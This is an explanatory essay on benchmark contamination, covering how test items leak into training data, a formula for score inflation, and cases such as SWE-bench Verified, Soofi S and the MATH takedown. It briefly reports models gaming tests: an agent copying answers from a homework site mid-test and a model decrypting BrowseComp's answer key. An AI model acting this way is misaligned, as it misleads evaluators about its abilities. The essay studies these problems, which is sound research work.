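# Test-only benchmarks: leaving out worked solutions and asking for answers that are single numbers

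## What a test-only benchmark is and how contamination raises its score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare language models, usually by the share of questions each model answers correctly. A test-only benchmark is one that its authors publish purely for measuring, with no part of it offered for training. Some authors publish the questions and correct answers but leave out the worked solutions, and they accept only answers that are a single number (an integer, decimal, fraction or percentage). They leave out the solutions mainly in the hope of limiting how much test material models learn from, and they ask for single numbers mainly because a short program can check them.

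### How a model comes to see a test

Developers train a language model in two broad stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, they train the model for weeks or months on a huge and varied collection of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. For mathematics and code, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer to a question and rewards the model if it is correct.

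Test questions can enter the pretraining data when a web crawl collects a benchmark's files or a blog post that discusses them. A fine-tuning dataset may also include copies of the questions.

Machine learning researchers have long split their data into a training set and a test set. Model builders can use the training set however they like, and researchers rank the models on the test set. GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, is split this way. The split works when evaluators know what each model trained on. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that when models train on the internet, evaluators neither know nor control what is in the training data.

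A test-only benchmark has no training set. This is less of a drawback than it once was, because a modern chat model can usually follow a new task from its instructions without training on the benchmark's format. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, comes as one set of questions, so *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for auditing multiple-choice benchmarks, had to split it in half to get a training portion. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, also has a rule against fine-tuning the tested models on any of its conversations, annotations or metadata. Anyone can download the files, though, so the rule relies on developers' goodwill.

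### One item, three releases

An item is one benchmark question together with whatever its authors publish alongside it. Here is a small one:

> A ferry leaves harbour with 48 passengers. At the first island, half of them get off. At the second island, a quarter of the passengers still aboard get off. Nobody gets on at either stop. What fraction of the original 48 passengers is still aboard?

The final answer is 3/8. The authors of a benchmark could release this item in any of the following forms.

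| Release | What the authors publish |
|---|---|
| Question only | The question |
| Question and final answer | The question, and "3/8" |
| Question, final answer and worked solution | The question, "3/8", and: "Half of 48 is 24, so 24 passengers stay aboard after the first island. A quarter of 24 is 6, and 24 − 6 = 18. The fraction is 18/48 = 3/8." |

A researcher needs only the questions to run the test, but scoring it also requires the answer key, which lists the final answers the authors consider correct. If the authors publish only the questions, they have to grade the responses themselves.

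A test of this kind can be run and scored without the worked solution, because the grader compares only final answers. But a student, or a model in fine-tuning, can learn from the solution that the quarter applies to the 24 people still aboard and not to the original 48. The solution also helps explain errors. A model that answers 1/4 has probably taken a quarter of 48, and a reader with the solution can see which step went wrong. Outsiders can also use the solution to check the answer key. If the authors had made the same mistake and printed 1/4, a careful reader could find the bad step in a published solution. With only the answer, the reader would know that they disagreed with the key but not why.

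Dataset papers often call a worked solution a "reasoning trace". This is confusing because people also use the phrase for the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. "Model trace" is a clearer name for the reasoning that the model under test writes.

Benchmarks commonly leave out worked solutions. Of the 20 well-known benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of leaked test items, only GSM8K supplies reasoning separate from the answer.

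### Contamination, practice and tuning to the test

Two students sit an exam and both score 92%. One reasoned through every question, and the other had seen the answer key. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use this pair to make the point that a score alone cannot tell an examiner which student is which. Contamination, in a definition close to theirs, is information about test items reaching a model by a route other than the ability being tested, so that its score can overstate that ability. (They count five routes, from test items in the training data to a model that looks up answers during the test.)

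If a model's training text contained the ferry question with "3/8" printed beneath it, the model may produce 3/8 without calculating anything. A model that has practiced on ten thousand other problems about fractions of a remainder, but never trained on this one, still has to work out the answer.

Some definitions of contamination are broader. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes exact copies and rewordings of test items, but also any data from the same distribution, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. By that definition, training on GSM8K's official training set is contamination, which is odd because the set was published for training. Angulo and colleagues also include problem patterns so familiar that a model can skip the intended reasoning. That is reasonable, since such a model may fail when the names and numbers change. But the narrower definition is more useful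 for deciding what to publish with an item, because benchmark authors can limit exposure to their own items by releasing less and can do little about similar problems elsewhere.

Some experimental evidence also supports treating the two separately. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed small Llama-2 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on known material. They subtracted each model's accuracy on paraphrased questions from its accuracy on the originals, then subtracted the base model's gap from the result. A model with the skill should do about equally well on both wordings, while one that memorised the originals should do better on those. The corrected gap averaged 18.7 percentage points among models trained on the test set and −1.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, among models trained only on the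 legitimate training set. The second group contained just two models, so its average is less certain.

Training on problems similar to those in a benchmark can also distort comparisons between models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models. For the same amount of pre-training computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The advantage vanished when the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same large set of similar problems, so the newer models had apparently just had more of this training. The researchers consider such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and propose giving every model the same amount before testing. Neither the training nor the remedy requires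 a benchmark to have its own training set. For example, the training material that accompanies MMLU consists of about 100,000 examples from other benchmarks.

What developers call "benchmaxxing" falls between honest practice and training on leaked answers. A developer writes questions that resemble a benchmark's, tunes the model to its answer format, or guesses what its grader rewards, all without the test items entering training. For the ferry item, this might mean generating thousands of problems about boats, buses and lifts that all end in a simple fraction. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* contrasts this with "benchleaking", in which the test items themselves enter training.

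Benchmaxxing and leakage are hard to tell apart from scores alone. The same study reran 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code, and the success rate of one model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones. The study interprets this drop as a sign of benchmaxxing. However, a model that had memorised the original tasks would also do worse on the altered ones, and Xiao and Cheng use a similar drop, on paraphrases, as their measure of leakage. There is better evidence of leakage when a model writes out test items that are not in its input, word for word and with the correct answers. The study found several base models that did this, but a model that never does it may still have seen the items.

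### How far a leak lifts the score

A simple model gives a feel for the sizes involved. Let s be the true solving rate, the share of items that the model can answer by ability. Let c be the share of items exposed in training, and r the chance that the model recalls the answer to an exposed item. Then

reported score = s + (1 − s) × c × r

The model solves a share s of the test items. Of the remaining 1 − s, a fraction c appeared in its training data, and the model recalls the answers to a fraction r of those. Recall therefore raises the score by (1 − s)cr. The factor 1 − s is there because recall adds nothing on items the model could solve anyway.

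Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark (s = 0.60), has seen 20% of the items (c = 0.20) and recalls 90% of the answers it has seen (r = 0.90). Contamination then raises its reported score by 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.072, or about seven points, to 0.672.

A weaker model gains more from the same leak. At s = 0.30 the score rises to 0.426, and at s = 0.90 only to 0.918. If every model has the same c and r, the formula raises all the scores and narrows the gaps between them but keeps them in order. This fits the results of Xiao and Cheng, who ranked 47 public models, mostly of the Llama-2 and Llama-3 generations, on original questions and on paraphrases. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The order can change when only some models have seen the items. For instance, a clean model that solves 65% of the benchmark is better than the contaminated model in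 the example but would rank below it.

One can solve the formula for s using the reported score, c and r, but outsiders seldom know c or r. The value of r also depends on the training process. In Xiao and Cheng's data, models trained for only one pass over the leaked test set showed a corrected gap of 0.062, a third of the gap under the default leak. Examiners of human students avoid a similar problem by using new questions. Severo, Silva-Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied medical exams in which about a fifth of the questions had appeared before, in *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy*. They estimated each student's real ability from the new questions and looked for an unexplained advantage on the old ones.

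*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a harsher score, "Anti-Hack", which marks every leaked item wrong but keeps it in the total. In the terms of the formula, this score is (1 − c) × s, or 0.48 for the example model whose true rate is 0.60. It is a lower bound on the model's ability and can be far below it. The base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test questions with their final answers, and its score there fell from 91.21 to 17.21 under this rule. But it earned those 17.21 points on the other 19.9% of the items, so it got about 86% of them right. Some of those items may also have leaked without the probe catching them, so 86% could itself be too high. Still, these figures don't suggest that the model can solve only a sixth of GSM8K. The same caution applies to the study's headline result, in which ERNIE drops from first to last of four models once leaked items earn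 no credit.

The formula assumes that exposure, recall and solving are independent. Exposed items must be as hard for the model as the rest, and the model must be as likely to recall an answer it could have worked out as one it could not. The formula also assumes that a wrong answer memorized from a web page never displaces a right one.

In real leaks, an item's exposure is probably not independent of whether the model can solve it. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, calls it plausible that easy items are more likely to recur online, since they are shorter and follow stock templates. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that specialists write hard items in controlled settings, from which fewer copies escape. If so, the formula overstates the gain, because the model would have solved most of the leaked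 items anyway. If the overall solving rate stays at 0.60 but the model can solve 80% of the exposed items without the leak, the gain halves to 0.036. If it can solve only 40% of them, the gain grows to 0.108.

Exposure also varies by subject. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% of them as contaminated, including 66.7% of the philosophy questions. They took nine questions per subject, so the philosophy figure is six out of nine, and finding a question on the web does not prove that any model trained on it. They estimate the score gain by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and by 0.4, which gives about 4 points overall. That rule assigns the largest gain to the most accurate models, but a model that can already solve every question gains nothing from a leak, which the factor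 1 − s accounts for.

Liu, Han and Li (2019) used nearly the same formula to simulate leaked exam questions in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*. In their simulation, a test taker either already knows the answer, with probability k, or answers from ability. The chance of a correct response is then k + (1 − k) × s, which equals s + (1 − s) × k, the formula above with k = c × r. They also make k change over time, setting k = 1 − e^(−λ(t − t₀)), where t₀ is the moment of the leak and λ is the speed at which it spreads, so k starts at zero and rises towards one. Something similar should hold for a published benchmark as copies accumulate online, with later models gaining more than earlier ones. If a benchmark's authors found a question on the internet, t₀ for that question is before the benchmark existed.

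## Questions taken from the internet

A found question is one that was on the open internet before a benchmark's authors chose it. Authors take found questions from competitions, exams, puzzle forums and public bug reports, mainly because writing good questions is slow and expensive. MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, contains 12,500 problems, each with a step-by-step solution, according to the *MATH* page in Inspect Evals, the UK government's library of model tests. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote new questions for GPQA, which contains 448, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GPQA*.

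Questions taken from the internet also vary more than questions a small team would write, because many people wrote them for many purposes. They often come with a record of how hard people find them. For example, MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty.

Suppose the ferry question in a benchmark had come from a puzzle forum. The thread contains the question, a couple of wrong guesses, and a reply that works through the steps to 3/8. A web crawl may have collected this thread years before the benchmark existed, so some models could have been trained on the answer.

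Publishing the question again creates a separate risk. The benchmark's file pairs the question with "3/8" and leaves out the wrong guesses, in a format that programs can easily read. Other people then copy the file into larger collections, translate it and post it elsewhere. The thread already makes the exposed share c in the earlier formula greater than zero, and the new copies can raise both c and the recall rate r. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence that copies matter. Its small models, pre-trained on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of MATH's test set, performed better with contamination.

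### Five routes to one puzzle

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five routes according to what reaches the model. They also ask which routes a held-out set would close. In a held-out set, the benchmark's keepers keep the questions private and run the test themselves. The table applies the five routes to the ferry puzzle.

| Route | What reaches the model | How it could happen with the ferry puzzle | Does a held-out set prevent it? |
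|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The benchmark item, in any form | A crawl collects the benchmark's file, or a reworded copy of it | Yes |
| Derivative | The source of the item | A crawl collects the forum thread | No |
| Temporal | A later event that settled the answer | It can't, since the answer was always 3/8 | Not relevant here |
| Distributional | The general pattern | The training data includes thousands of problems about fractions of a remainder | No |
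| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A model with web search opens the thread | Only partly |

A model's training date matters for questions about future events, such as how many passengers a ferry company will carry next year. A model trained after the company publishes its figures could recall the number instead of forecasting it. Most mathematical puzzles don't have this problem because their answers don't depend on later events.

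The forum thread counts as derivative exposure, though this is less obvious because it contains the item word for word. Angulo and colleagues classify exposure as direct or derivative by whether holding the benchmark out would have prevented it, and here it would not have, because the thread was there first. Their own example is a private genetics benchmark built from published case reports. The forum thread is a worse case because it already contains both the question and the answer, while someone still has to turn a case report into a question.

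Angulo and colleagues claim that a held-out set prevents only direct exposure. This is partly true by definition, since they define direct exposure as the kind that holding out prevents. The claim also matters in practice for questions taken from the internet, because the original thread with the ferry puzzle stays online even if the benchmark's maintainers keep their copy private.

The claim is too pessimistic for original questions. If somebody invents the ferry puzzle and never publishes it, there is no source document for a crawl to collect and no web page for a search engine to find. The temporal route doesn't apply either. A model could still learn the general pattern by training on similar problems, but that is closer to practice than to a leak.

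Leaving out the worked solution also fails to hide it when the question was found online, because the authors can't edit the forum where it was posted. They may publish only the question and "3/8", but a crawler that visited the thread still has the reply that works through 24, 6 and 18. Publishing the question also makes the thread easier to find, since anyone building a training set can paste the question into a search engine and put the solution back. Omitting the solution does avoid adding another clean copy of the reasoning, but this helps much less than it would for a new question, whose only worked solution may be in the authors' own notes.

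Few evaluators discuss the problem. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check published evaluations, including model developers' system cards and benchmark papers, for eight kinds of disclosure. Of the 38 documents in the final count, none fully reported whether the source material was public, and only 11% mentioned the issue.

### Public bug reports as a test

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, shows the risk of leaving a test's source public. Each task comes from a resolved bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the old code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. The real fix is in the project's public history.

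OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the hidden tests reject correct work, and models have learned some of the fixes in training.

For the first problem, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the cases. OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that models tend to fail, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the full 500. These faults remained even though three experts had reviewed every task before the benchmark's release, when the 500 were chosen from a pool of 1,699. Questions taken from the internet therefore still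 need careful checking, even though nobody has to write them.

The first evidence of contamination came from OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

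OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to test whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the tasks. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to try different prompts. All three models reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

GPT-5 had access to the correct fix, so its questions could have given the answer away. OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI does not report how many tasks the models recalled, so readers cannot work out how much the leak raised their scores.

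The two problems also make each other worse. A model is unlikely to guess the name of a parameter that the description leaves out, so its true solving rate s on such a task is close to zero, and nearly all of its score comes from recall. Recall adds much less when the leaked items are mostly easy ones that the model would have solved anyway.

OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro for now because the same probing found fewer and milder leaks there. It also wants more benchmarks with privately written tasks, like its own GDPval, where experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. It admits this takes a lot of resources.

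### How much test text is on the web

Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches large public text collections for benchmark questions and reports the percentage of each benchmark's entries that it flags. The collections include the Pile, from 2020, and six web snapshots that the non-profit archive Common Crawl made in the first half of 2025.

| Benchmark | The Pile | Lowest of the six 2025 snapshots | Highest of the six |
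|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 40.0% |
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 0.7% | 74.2% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| SWE-bench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Many of MMLU's questions come from practice exams and other sources online. The benchmark was released in 2020, and 13.2% of its questions appear in a text collection from the same year. At least some of these matches probably come from the original web pages, since copies of the benchmark had had little time to spread.

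AIME 2024 is a set of questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition in which every answer is an integer. The Pile is too old to contain them, but two of the 2025 snapshots contain 40% of them. The monitor can't show whether they came from forum discussions of the competition or from copies made for testing models. Both are common. For example, *American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) 2025* (Zhang, 2025) provides the following year's questions as a dataset.

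The GSM8K figures rise from 0.7% in one snapshot to 74.2% in the next, then fall to 7.3%. Each snapshot covers a different sample of pages, so a single page that lists most of the test set could cause a jump like this. MGSM, which consists of GSM8K questions in other languages, peaks at 72.8% in the same snapshot, which makes a common source more likely. A developer who combines several snapshots gets the questions from all of them, so the peaks matter more than the average.

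A benchmark with a low figure can still be contaminated. The monitor finds almost no SWE-bench text, yet the three models OpenAI probed could recall details of some tasks or their fixes. The monitor looks for a task's description in general web text, but a model can learn the fix from the project's code and release notes. A high figure is also hard to interpret, because the monitor matches only the question or passage, and the page may not include the answer.

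### Reworded and similar questions

People who repost a puzzle often change it a little, for example by turning a ferry into a bus or 48 passengers into 80. An exact text search misses such copies. It can also miss discussions and fragments of solutions, as Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for these looser copies in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pre-training data. A program first picked out the training examples closest in meaning to each test item. A language model then judged whether learning to solve each example would be enough to solve the item. The researchers call an example that meets this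 standard a "semantic duplicate".

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Of the filters that model developers use to remove test questions from training data, none caught more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs on its own. Together, the filters caught 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

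These figures are less alarming than they sound because they use a broad definition of a duplicate. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the match in the training data is a different function that does the same job. Any large collection of Python code will contain such a function, and having seen one is a normal part of a human programmer's experience. So the 100% for MBPP is weak evidence of a leak, though it shows that the benchmark can't test how models handle unfamiliar tasks.

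The researchers' training experiments are more informative. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves with either kind of copy. On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the training half and 9 on the other, while reworded copies added 2 points on the training half and 7 on the other.

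Fine-tuning on text that was only similar in meaning to MuSR's items barely changed accuracy. Scores on related benchmarks also mostly stayed flat. The researchers conclude that the models learned something specific to the benchmark and little about reasoning in general. They may be right, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark they compared with MuSR, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. The model was also trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better reasoning from the teacher brought larger gains, so training on question text alone might raise scores less.

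In another experiment, they mixed reworded MuSR items into the training data at a realistic rate, about 4 in every 10,000 examples. Accuracy on the unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points in the three models they tried. But they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the rate must come from other benchmarks. The experiment shows how much such exposure could raise a score, but not whether it has raised any real MuSR score.

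A model that trained on many versions of the ferry puzzle should do well on both the original and a paraphrase, so the paraphrase test that Xiao and Cheng used to measure leaks would detect little or nothing. For the same reason, authors can't make a found question safe just by rewording it.

A German research consortium accidentally trained Soofi S, an open language model released in July 2026, on reworded test questions from GPQA. Readers found the questions when they inspected the training data after the release, and the consortium confirmed the finding in a new version of its technical report, as The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) describes. The team had meant to use only the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but Hugging Face, which hosts it, stores all its test questions under the default label "train", and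 the team's software selected data by that label. An audit found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA.

Experts wrote new questions for GPQA, so old forum threads were not the source of the problem. GPQA also asks people not to post its examples in plain text online. The consortium's software took the questions from the published dataset, because a test-only benchmark can look like training data to a program that reads only labels. People who publish such benchmarks can at least make sure their files are labelled "test".

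The leak was hard to see in the scores. During training, Soofi S's score on GPQA's hardest subset rose from 32.3 to 43.4 with no sudden jump, and it improved by similar amounts on other tests. The original release also reported that Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher on this subset than an Nvidia model with the same architecture. It's unclear how much of the improvement or the lead came from the leaked questions. The consortium dropped GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison, and their ranking did not change.

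The consortium now compares its training data with all its test questions instead of relying on labels. That should catch exact copies but may miss reworded ones, given how badly the filters in Spiesberger and colleagues' study did. Outsiders found this leak by searching the public training data, which they could not have done with a closed model.

### Looking up the answer during the test

A model with web access can find the answer to a question it never trained on. It can search for part of the ferry puzzle, open the forum thread and copy the answer, 3/8.

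Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens on six sets of medical questions. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, a system that searches the web and reads pages over many steps before answering. A second model then judged whether those pages gave away the answer.

On MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, the system found the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions, or about 24%. The rate on the other five sets was between 1% and 8%. Exam-preparation sites, question banks and forums reproduce many of these questions, so the system didn't have to find the benchmark's own files. In one case it found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, abandoned its earlier reasoning and gave that answer. Blocking only the sites that host datasets would not have prevented this.

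The leaks raised the MedMCQA score by less than the 24% suggests. The system got about 95% of the leaked questions right, but it also got 84% to 90% right when it had found neither the answer nor the text of the question. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest, the leaks added only one to three points to the total.

Wang and colleagues' headline figure is a score inflation of up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general benchmark. The system scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those for which its searches found no dataset hosts or exam sites. The 4% appears to be the difference between these two scores. However, the system found the answer to only three of the questions, which could raise the score by two points at most. The rest of the gap may have other causes, such as a difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions.

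The risk also depends heavily on the system under test. Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to fewer than 3% of the questions in MedQA, another medical set. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions sampled. This supports Angulo and colleagues' view that a benchmark's authors can't promise that a model won't find its answers, because that depends on each run. Whoever runs the test has to switch off web access, or record every page the model opens and check the record afterwards.

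The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) lists a related incident, in which a model identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, and got answers from the test's key.

### When the owner objects

Whoever wrote a question found online may own the rights to it. In January 2025, Art of Problem Solving (2025), a company that teaches competition mathematics, asked Hugging Face to take down the MATH dataset. It had compared MATH with the problems in Alcumus, its online practice system, and found close matches for more than 10,000 of MATH's 12,500 problems. It suspected that many of the remaining problems came from Alcumus too.

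Some of the matching problems came from competitions, whose organisers had allowed the company to use them in Alcumus. The company's staff had written the rest. They had also written all the solutions in Alcumus, including those for the competition problems, and the company said that MATH contained copies of these as well. The company asked Hugging Face to remove any other datasets derived from MATH.

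Hugging Face disabled the dataset, and its *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* now carries a notice that cites US copyright law. Inspect Evals switched to another copy, called MATH-lighteval, and still offers the test. Infini-gram mini found 8.2% of the questions from MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark, in a web snapshot from around June 2025, months after the complaint.

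The takedown removed the original source but did little about contamination, because it couldn't affect models already trained on the problems. It also left researchers to rely on copies that other people maintain. If those copies differ, for example because one corrects a wrong answer, scores from different laboratories are harder to compare.

A permissive licence on a dataset doesn't necessarily give authors the right to publish questions they found in it, because a licence can pass on only the rights that the person granting it holds. Zhang released the AIME 2025 dataset under a licence that generally lets people copy, change and redistribute it, even commercially, but the competition's organisers may hold rights of their own.

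Leaving out worked solutions would help more here than it does against contamination. If MATH had contained only questions and final answers, Art of Problem Solving could not have made its broadest complaint, which covered the solutions to every problem taken from Alcumus. It could still have objected to the use of problems its own staff wrote.

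## The argument for leaving out worked solutions

Benchmark authors who leave out worked solutions to protect a test rely on four premises:

1. Developers train models on what benchmark authors publish, including the solutions.
2. A solution gives away more than the question and the final answer do.
3. Researchers can score the test without the solutions.
4. Developers can't easily get the solutions elsewhere.

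If all four are true, leaving out the solutions makes a leak less harmful and doesn't get in the way of scoring.

Scoring without solutions is easy, but outsiders then have less to check the answer key against. Keeping solutions away from developers is much harder, because many questions taken from existing sources already have solutions online, and a capable model can often write its own solution to a new question. Leaving solutions out could still help if models learn published solutions and those solutions raise scores more than answers alone would. Researchers can test both conditions experimentally.

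### The reasons authors give

*CMATH* (2023), a set of Chinese elementary-school word problems, is a test-only benchmark whose answers are all single numbers. One problem starts with 32 people on a bus, adds 15, removes 4 and asks how many are left. The dataset includes the answer, 43, and the number of reasoning steps, 2, but not the steps themselves. The stated reason is that "our dataset is intended for test-only purposes", with no mention of contamination. Presumably its authors saw worked solutions as training material, which a test doesn't need.

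*First Proof* (2026) shows more concern about leaks. Its mathematicians tried roughly 20 research-level questions on commercial models before choosing their final set, and switched off the option to share their conversations for training. They kept their own proofs private, uploaded them in encrypted form, and planned to release them about a week after the questions. This protects the test only for that week, but lets everyone check the proofs afterwards.

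*ARB* (2023), a benchmark of advanced reasoning problems, restricts access to its questions and final answers as well as its worked solutions. Users request the problems through a programming interface, "out of concern for data contamination", because the authors saw no other sure way to keep web crawlers out. Scale Labs, which also runs benchmarks, warns that when all of a benchmark's data is public, some models will score too well because they have memorised the test or trained on very similar data.

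Benchmark authors who worry most about contamination either hide more than the solutions or hide the solutions only temporarily. Permanently leaving out the solutions while publishing everything else is a compromise, and its value depends on how much of the harm from contamination comes from the solutions.

### Do models learn what benchmark authors publish?

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested this on four public base models. Each model received a few solved examples followed by a test question. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so after answering it will often make up another question in the same format. Evaluators normally cut it off at that point. This test removed the stopping rules and let each model write until it reached a length limit.

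After answering a question, some of the models went on, without being asked, to write other real questions from the same test set, which was supposedly not in their training data. The researchers compared this extra text with the benchmark, excluding the question they had asked and the examples they had supplied.

An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, any accompanying options or passage, and the correct answer together. Differences in capitalization and spacing didn't matter, but a paraphrase, an equivalent formula or a program with renamed variables didn't count as a match. A model is very unlikely to reproduce an item this exactly by luck, except in WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a single word. A model that sees one sentence can guess the other, and all four models "leaked" 12% to 15% of WinoGrande.

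The table shows how much of several other benchmarks the models wrote out. The last column gives the highest rate among DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Hy3-preview-Base and MiMo-V2.5-Base.

| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base: question | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base: full item with answer | Highest of the other three: full item with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.0% | 80.1% | 5.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 89.0% | 85.4% | 0.0% |
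| GPQA | 44.6% | 34.6% | 0.0% |
| HumanEval | 98.2% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 98.8% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| MATH-500 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The GSM8K figures are good evidence that ERNIE trained on the questions, but they don't show how many of the solutions it learned, because the model only had to produce the right final number. The researchers defined a stricter level that would also require the published reasoning, but they didn't use it because they thought it would apply only to GSM8K, although MATH, the source of MATH-500, has solutions too. They print one output in which ERNIE writes out the next two GSM8K questions with their worked solutions, but they don't report how often this happens.

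ERNIE may not even have memorised all the final numbers. It can solve most GSM8K problems, so it could write out a question from memory and then work out the answer. The solved examples in the prompt also contained reasoning, so it would have written some reasoning in any case.

HumanEval gives better evidence about solutions because the answer to each of its 164 short programming tasks is a complete program, which is much closer to a worked solution than a number is. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of the tasks and their published programs word for word, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them. MiMo reproduced 73.8%.

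HumanEval+ uses the same tasks with stricter tests, and its reference programs can differ from the originals. ERNIE wrote out almost every question again but matched only 6.1% of the HumanEval+ programs. The most likely explanation is that it had memorised the original program published with each question. This supports the first premise, that at least some models learn published solutions along with the questions.

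#### How much the leaks were worth

GPQA's questions are hard enough to separate memory from ability. When ERNIE wrote out a GPQA question with all its options, it also gave the correct answer 91% of the time. In the ordinary test, it correctly answered only about 50% of the questions it had not reproduced in full, so it must have memorized many of the answers.

But it didn't always use them. The published scores imply that it answered about 76% of the leaked GPQA questions correctly in the ordinary test. If the leaked questions are as hard as the others, the true solving rate s is 0.50. The earlier formula then gives a recall rate r of about 0.5, and the leak accounts for about nine of the 59 points the model scored. For GSM8K, the same calculation gives a recall rate of about 0.4 and a gain of about five points. So a model can write out an item in one setting and still fail to recall its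 answer in another.

#### Why the results differ between models

All four developers could have downloaded the same public files, yet the other three models reproduced only 0.8%, 4.4% and 5.1% of GSM8K. Publishing an item doesn't guarantee that developers will train on it. Some developers may filter their data better, or their training data may have contained fewer copies. Still, people who publish a benchmark can't control who trains on it, and one careless developer is enough to make a comparison between models unreliable.

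The zero for MATH-500 is weak evidence that the models never saw it. MATH-500 contains only 500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, so a model that had learned the full test set in order would mostly continue with problems outside the 500. The models also had a lower limit on text per question than on GSM8K, and their answers had to match the published ones exactly, so equivalent expressions didn't count.

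The researchers also tested later stages of training, using Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks graded by hidden tests. As with worked solutions, the model never sees these tests while it works. In 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned rules that appeared in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so in one. When the researchers had the models list their instructions, the counts were 34 out of 66 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and 6 out of 66 for Kimi-K3.

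One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the allowed range of notes for all four voices, as the hidden tests required. Harmony textbooks give standard vocal ranges, so this example is less convincing than it looks. Another model counted the cases, so some of the others may also be good guesses. But the jump from one version of Kimi to the next is hard to explain by guessing alone.

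### Training on copies of MATH
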